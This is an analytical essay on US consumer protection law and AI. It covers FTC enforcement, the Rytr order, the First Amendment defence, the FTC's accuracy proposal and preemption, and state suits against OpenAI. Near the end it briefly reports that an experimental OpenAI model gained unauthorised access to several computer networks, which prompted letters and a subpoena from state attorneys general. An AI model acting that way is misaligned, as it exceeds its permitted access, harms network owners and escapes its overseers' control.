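Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a company breaks the law if it lies about what its AI can do. Sayyed, who criticised the FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, still endorsed its premise that AI has no exemption from Section 5. He cited Workado, DoNotPay, Evolv Technologies and IntelliVision, all of which the FTC had pursued over their claims. People disagree about harm that involves no such lie, and about who should deal with it.

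Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, would enforce existing law against AI companies as he would against any other company, but would not go beyond it. He sees the FTC as an enforcer of general rules about business conduct, not as a regulator of AI.

TechFreedom, the think tank that published Sayyed's comment, wants a single federal AI standard that state attorneys general could enforce. State legislatures would presumably lose much of their power to write their own AI rules.

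Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and his co-authors think lawmakers must set substantive limits on AI. Hartzog told a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles were necessary but only "half measures". On this view, the law should forbid some AI systems even if they are accurate and honestly advertised.

Like Ferguson, Kshirsagar thinks old law can cover new technology. But he also signed the 2023 request for audits and standards, so he evidently does not think enforcement is enough by itself. In the writings discussed here, he does not call for bans on particular kinds of AI or say whether federal law should override state AI laws. His work on the Charter case supported state enforcement against a preemption defence, but he was arguing for a client.

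### Harm without a false claim

An unfairness claim is the obvious legal tool against a company that has misled nobody, provided the injury passes the federal test. The FTC tried one against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. Users could type a few words about a product and get a review full of details they had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews and a few had generated tens of thousands.

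The FTC alleged that Rytr's review generator gave subscribers the means to deceive other people, and that offering it was unfair. The agency did not accuse Rytr of lying to its subscribers. Rytr settled and agreed to stop selling review-generating services.

Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented. Holyoak objected that the complaint did not show that anyone had posted a fake review written with the tool, so the FTC had no evidence of substantial injury. She also thought the majority had overlooked the tool's benefits, such as helping people draft honest reviews. Ferguson argued that a tool with lawful uses is not illegal merely because someone might use it to commit fraud.

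Holyoak's objection to the evidence had merit. Someone who generates 10,000 reviews is probably not describing their own purchases, but the FTC could have looked for those reviews online. Finding them would have answered much of her objection, but not Ferguson's objection to holding a toolmaker responsible for its customers' fraud.

In December 2025, under Chairman Ferguson, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It concluded that the complaint did not meet the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. No court ruled on either view, so a future commission could try the theory again. Until then, the FTC is unlikely to call an AI tool unfair just because customers could misuse it.

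The dissents are weaker when a system causes harm while doing what its seller intended. When a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a tenant, the harm doesn't come from a customer misusing the software. States have already used consumer protection law in cases like this. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled under its consumer protection statute with a student loan company it had accused of using discriminatory AI to screen applicants. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) lists California, Oregon and New Jersey as other states that have said biased AI decisions can violate bans on unfair or deceptive practices.

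Sometimes a deception claim is available too. In a joint comment to the FTC, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and 20 other attorneys general said that a hiring tool that automatically rejects older applicants, for example, could be unfair or deceptive if the seller offers it as a lawful way to screen people. This is close to the argument that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose, because an employer buying such a tool expects to be able to use it legally.

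None of this gives Hartzog what he wants. The unfairness standard ordinarily excludes emotional harm, so it is a poor way to stop an accurate surveillance system that people simply find oppressive.

### The First Amendment defence

In his 2022 article on dark patterns, Kshirsagar predicted that companies would use the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as a defence. The defence has since come up in AI litigation. A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit.

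OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The second argument would be less useful against a deception claim, since deception law covers services as well as goods.

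False advertising is the easiest case for the government, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Workado could not have defended its "98 percent" claim as free expression. A free-speech defence is stronger when the government regulates how a product behaves.

Kshirsagar (2026) took up that harder problem for social media in *How FTC v. Meta Reshapes the Debate on Social Media*. He thought courts were stuck between two analogies. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws on content moderation, some justices compared platforms to telephone companies, which carry everyone's messages. The majority compared them to newspaper editors, who choose what to publish and have strong free speech rights.

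Kshirsagar's evidence against both analogies came from an antitrust case that the FTC lost. Judge James Boasberg found that people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and about 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends and family. Kshirsagar concluded that the platforms no longer worked like telephone lines between friends.

Kshirsagar didn't think platforms worked like editors either, because their feeds select whatever keeps people watching. In Meta's internal experiments, enabling the short videos it calls Reels increased time spent by 48%, while showing Facebook users 20% more content from friends made almost no difference. He connected this to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody* that an algorithm might deserve less protection if it does not carry out a platform's editorial policy.

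He proposed that courts treat this optimisation as commercial conduct that affects speech only incidentally. The government would then have to show that a law regulating it serves a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. This test is much easier to meet than the one for laws that target particular content, which few laws pass. He thought it would let states require disclosures about how feeds work, make platforms offer a feed based on users' own subscriptions, or restrict features such as infinite scroll, but not ban viewpoints or require "fairness".

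Kshirsagar said a headline writer means to communicate something, while a feed only calculates how users are likely to react. He was answering the objection that newspapers also write sensational headlines to sell copies. But the same feed may apply a platform's content policies while maximising viewing time, and a court would have to separate the two functions. Boasberg did not have to do that, because he was deciding whether Meta had a monopoly. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has treated "like" counts as protected editorial choices, a decision Kshirsagar criticised. He is proposing that courts adopt his framework, which does not describe current law.

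Kshirsagar does not extend the argument to AI outputs. It might apply to some chatbot features, such as automatic prompts that encourage people to keep talking whatever the subject. It fits a chatbot's answers much less well. He argues that feeds operate without regard to what other people's posts mean, but a chatbot composes the text, and a government that objects to an answer usually objects to its content.

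### Federal policy and state law

The FTC's July 2026 proposal on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI has this problem, and also challenges the states. It began with a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain how Section 5 would displace state laws that require companies to alter their models' "truthful outputs".

Under the proposal, secretly steering a model's answers can count as deception. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company could not defend itself by saying that it altered the outputs to comply with a state statute, and federal law might override a statute that required the deception.

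Suppose a company adjusts a hiring model to reduce its legal risk under a state discrimination law, and the model then rejects fewer applicants from one group. The FTC would want to know whether the employers using the model expected an unadjusted prediction. If they did and the company never told them about the change, the company might have deceived them.

The company could protect itself by disclosing the adjustment, though a sentence buried in its terms of service might not be enough. This option weakens the case for preemption, because the state and federal laws do not conflict if a company can obey the state law and also tell its users what it has done. The FTC could still argue, less directly, that state laws obstruct federal policy by leading companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully.

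The FTC's main example, Colorado's AI law, has also changed. In its press release, the FTC said the law apparently coerced companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives". But Colorado had replaced it in May, before it took effect, with a narrower law centred on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC maintains that the new law raises similar concerns because it may make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers.

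The 21 attorneys general replied that the FTC cannot override state law with a policy statement and that the decision belongs to Congress or the courts. The FTC itself concedes that the FTC Act has no clause displacing state law. Although TechFreedom (2026) favours a single federal standard, it had made a similar point in March. It wrote that state bans on unfair or deceptive practices have long been valid unless they conflict with federal law so badly that both cannot stand.

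The attorneys general also disputed the idea that a model has a neutral output that state law might distort. Companies shape a model when they choose its training data and fine-tune it, and many block answers that could help someone build a weapon. The attorneys general thought most customers would expect a product to comply with the law.

They were wrong to claim that no such adjustment reduces accuracy. If a company changes a hiring model to select groups at more equal rates, the model may match past hiring records less closely. Whether that makes the model worse depends on how fairly those records measured job performance. But the FTC has not justified its view that correcting for discrimination deceives consumers, either. The attorneys general noted that it cited no earlier enforcement action to support that view.

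They also criticised the FTC for saying that hallucinations, the false answers models give because of technical limits, do not in themselves violate Section 5. They argued that as the technology improves, companies may be able to prevent more of these errors, and leaving them in could become a design choice. The FTC does accept that a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often its product hallucinates.

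EFF (2026), a digital rights group, joined Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future in opposing the proposal on free speech grounds. They objected that the FTC would decide which AI outputs were accurate enough. Kshirsagar doesn't discuss the proposal in the article, but his commercial conduct framework would probably not help the FTC here, because he limits it to rules that don't regulate content.

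The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even if the statement became final, courts would not have to accept the FTC's view of preemption.

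The proposal poses little threat to the kind of case Kshirsagar used to bring, because a state that sues over an invented accuracy figure is enforcing much the same rule as Section 5. Congress could do more damage by reviving the moratorium on state AI regulation it considered in 2025, which could block these suits too if its wording covered general consumer protection law.

### Acting before the harm is done

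Brennen and colleagues identify a different weakness in general bans on unfair and deceptive practices. Enforcers may do nothing until someone has suffered harm, and the laws do not require a company to audit its algorithm or assess its effects before using it.

The substantiation requirement partly addresses this, because a company must have evidence for its advertising claims before it makes them. But the requirement doesn't apply when a company makes no such claims. An insurer, for example, can use AI to decide insurance claims without promising policyholders anything about the model's accuracy. Brennen and colleagues found that neither federal nor state law requires insurers to test such models for accuracy. The audits that Kshirsagar and his co-signatories requested in 2023 could help close that gap.

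Enforcement is also slow. New York's case against Charter took more than three years from investigation to settlement, and AI companies can replace a model several times in that period. A settlement could still get customers refunds and restrict future advertising, but the model at issue might no longer be in use, so investigators would need to secure test results and internal records early.

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page for parents and responding "Not so". According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks.

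That allegation about advertising resembles an ordinary deception case, but the state also brought product liability, negligence and unfairness claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state wants civil penalties and an order stopping OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

The case spent part of the summer in federal court, as Charter's had. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

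An injunction is the best answer to the complaint that consumer law always arrives late, because a court can order a company to stop before it harms more people. But Florida is asking for much more than New York got from Charter. A judge who granted the whole request would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail for a model that does not exist yet. That is different from judging whether a company deceived its customers, and Hartzog would leave the decision to lawmakers.

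Several other states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation, and that the states want internal documents on user data, the safety of minors and advertising. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), that it would respond "constructively". The states have not announced a result.

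In August, 15 State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to Altman about an experimental OpenAI model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. None of them had signed the objection to the FTC's proposal. All 15 were Republicans, while most of the objectors were Democrats, so attorneys general in both parties are willing to challenge AI companies.

Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state is looking for violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, among other laws. That act may be hard to apply here, because the owners of the networks were not necessarily OpenAI's customers and may not have relied on anything it said. Alabama would have a more familiar case if the subpoenaed documents showed that OpenAI had promised the public safeguards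 it did not have.
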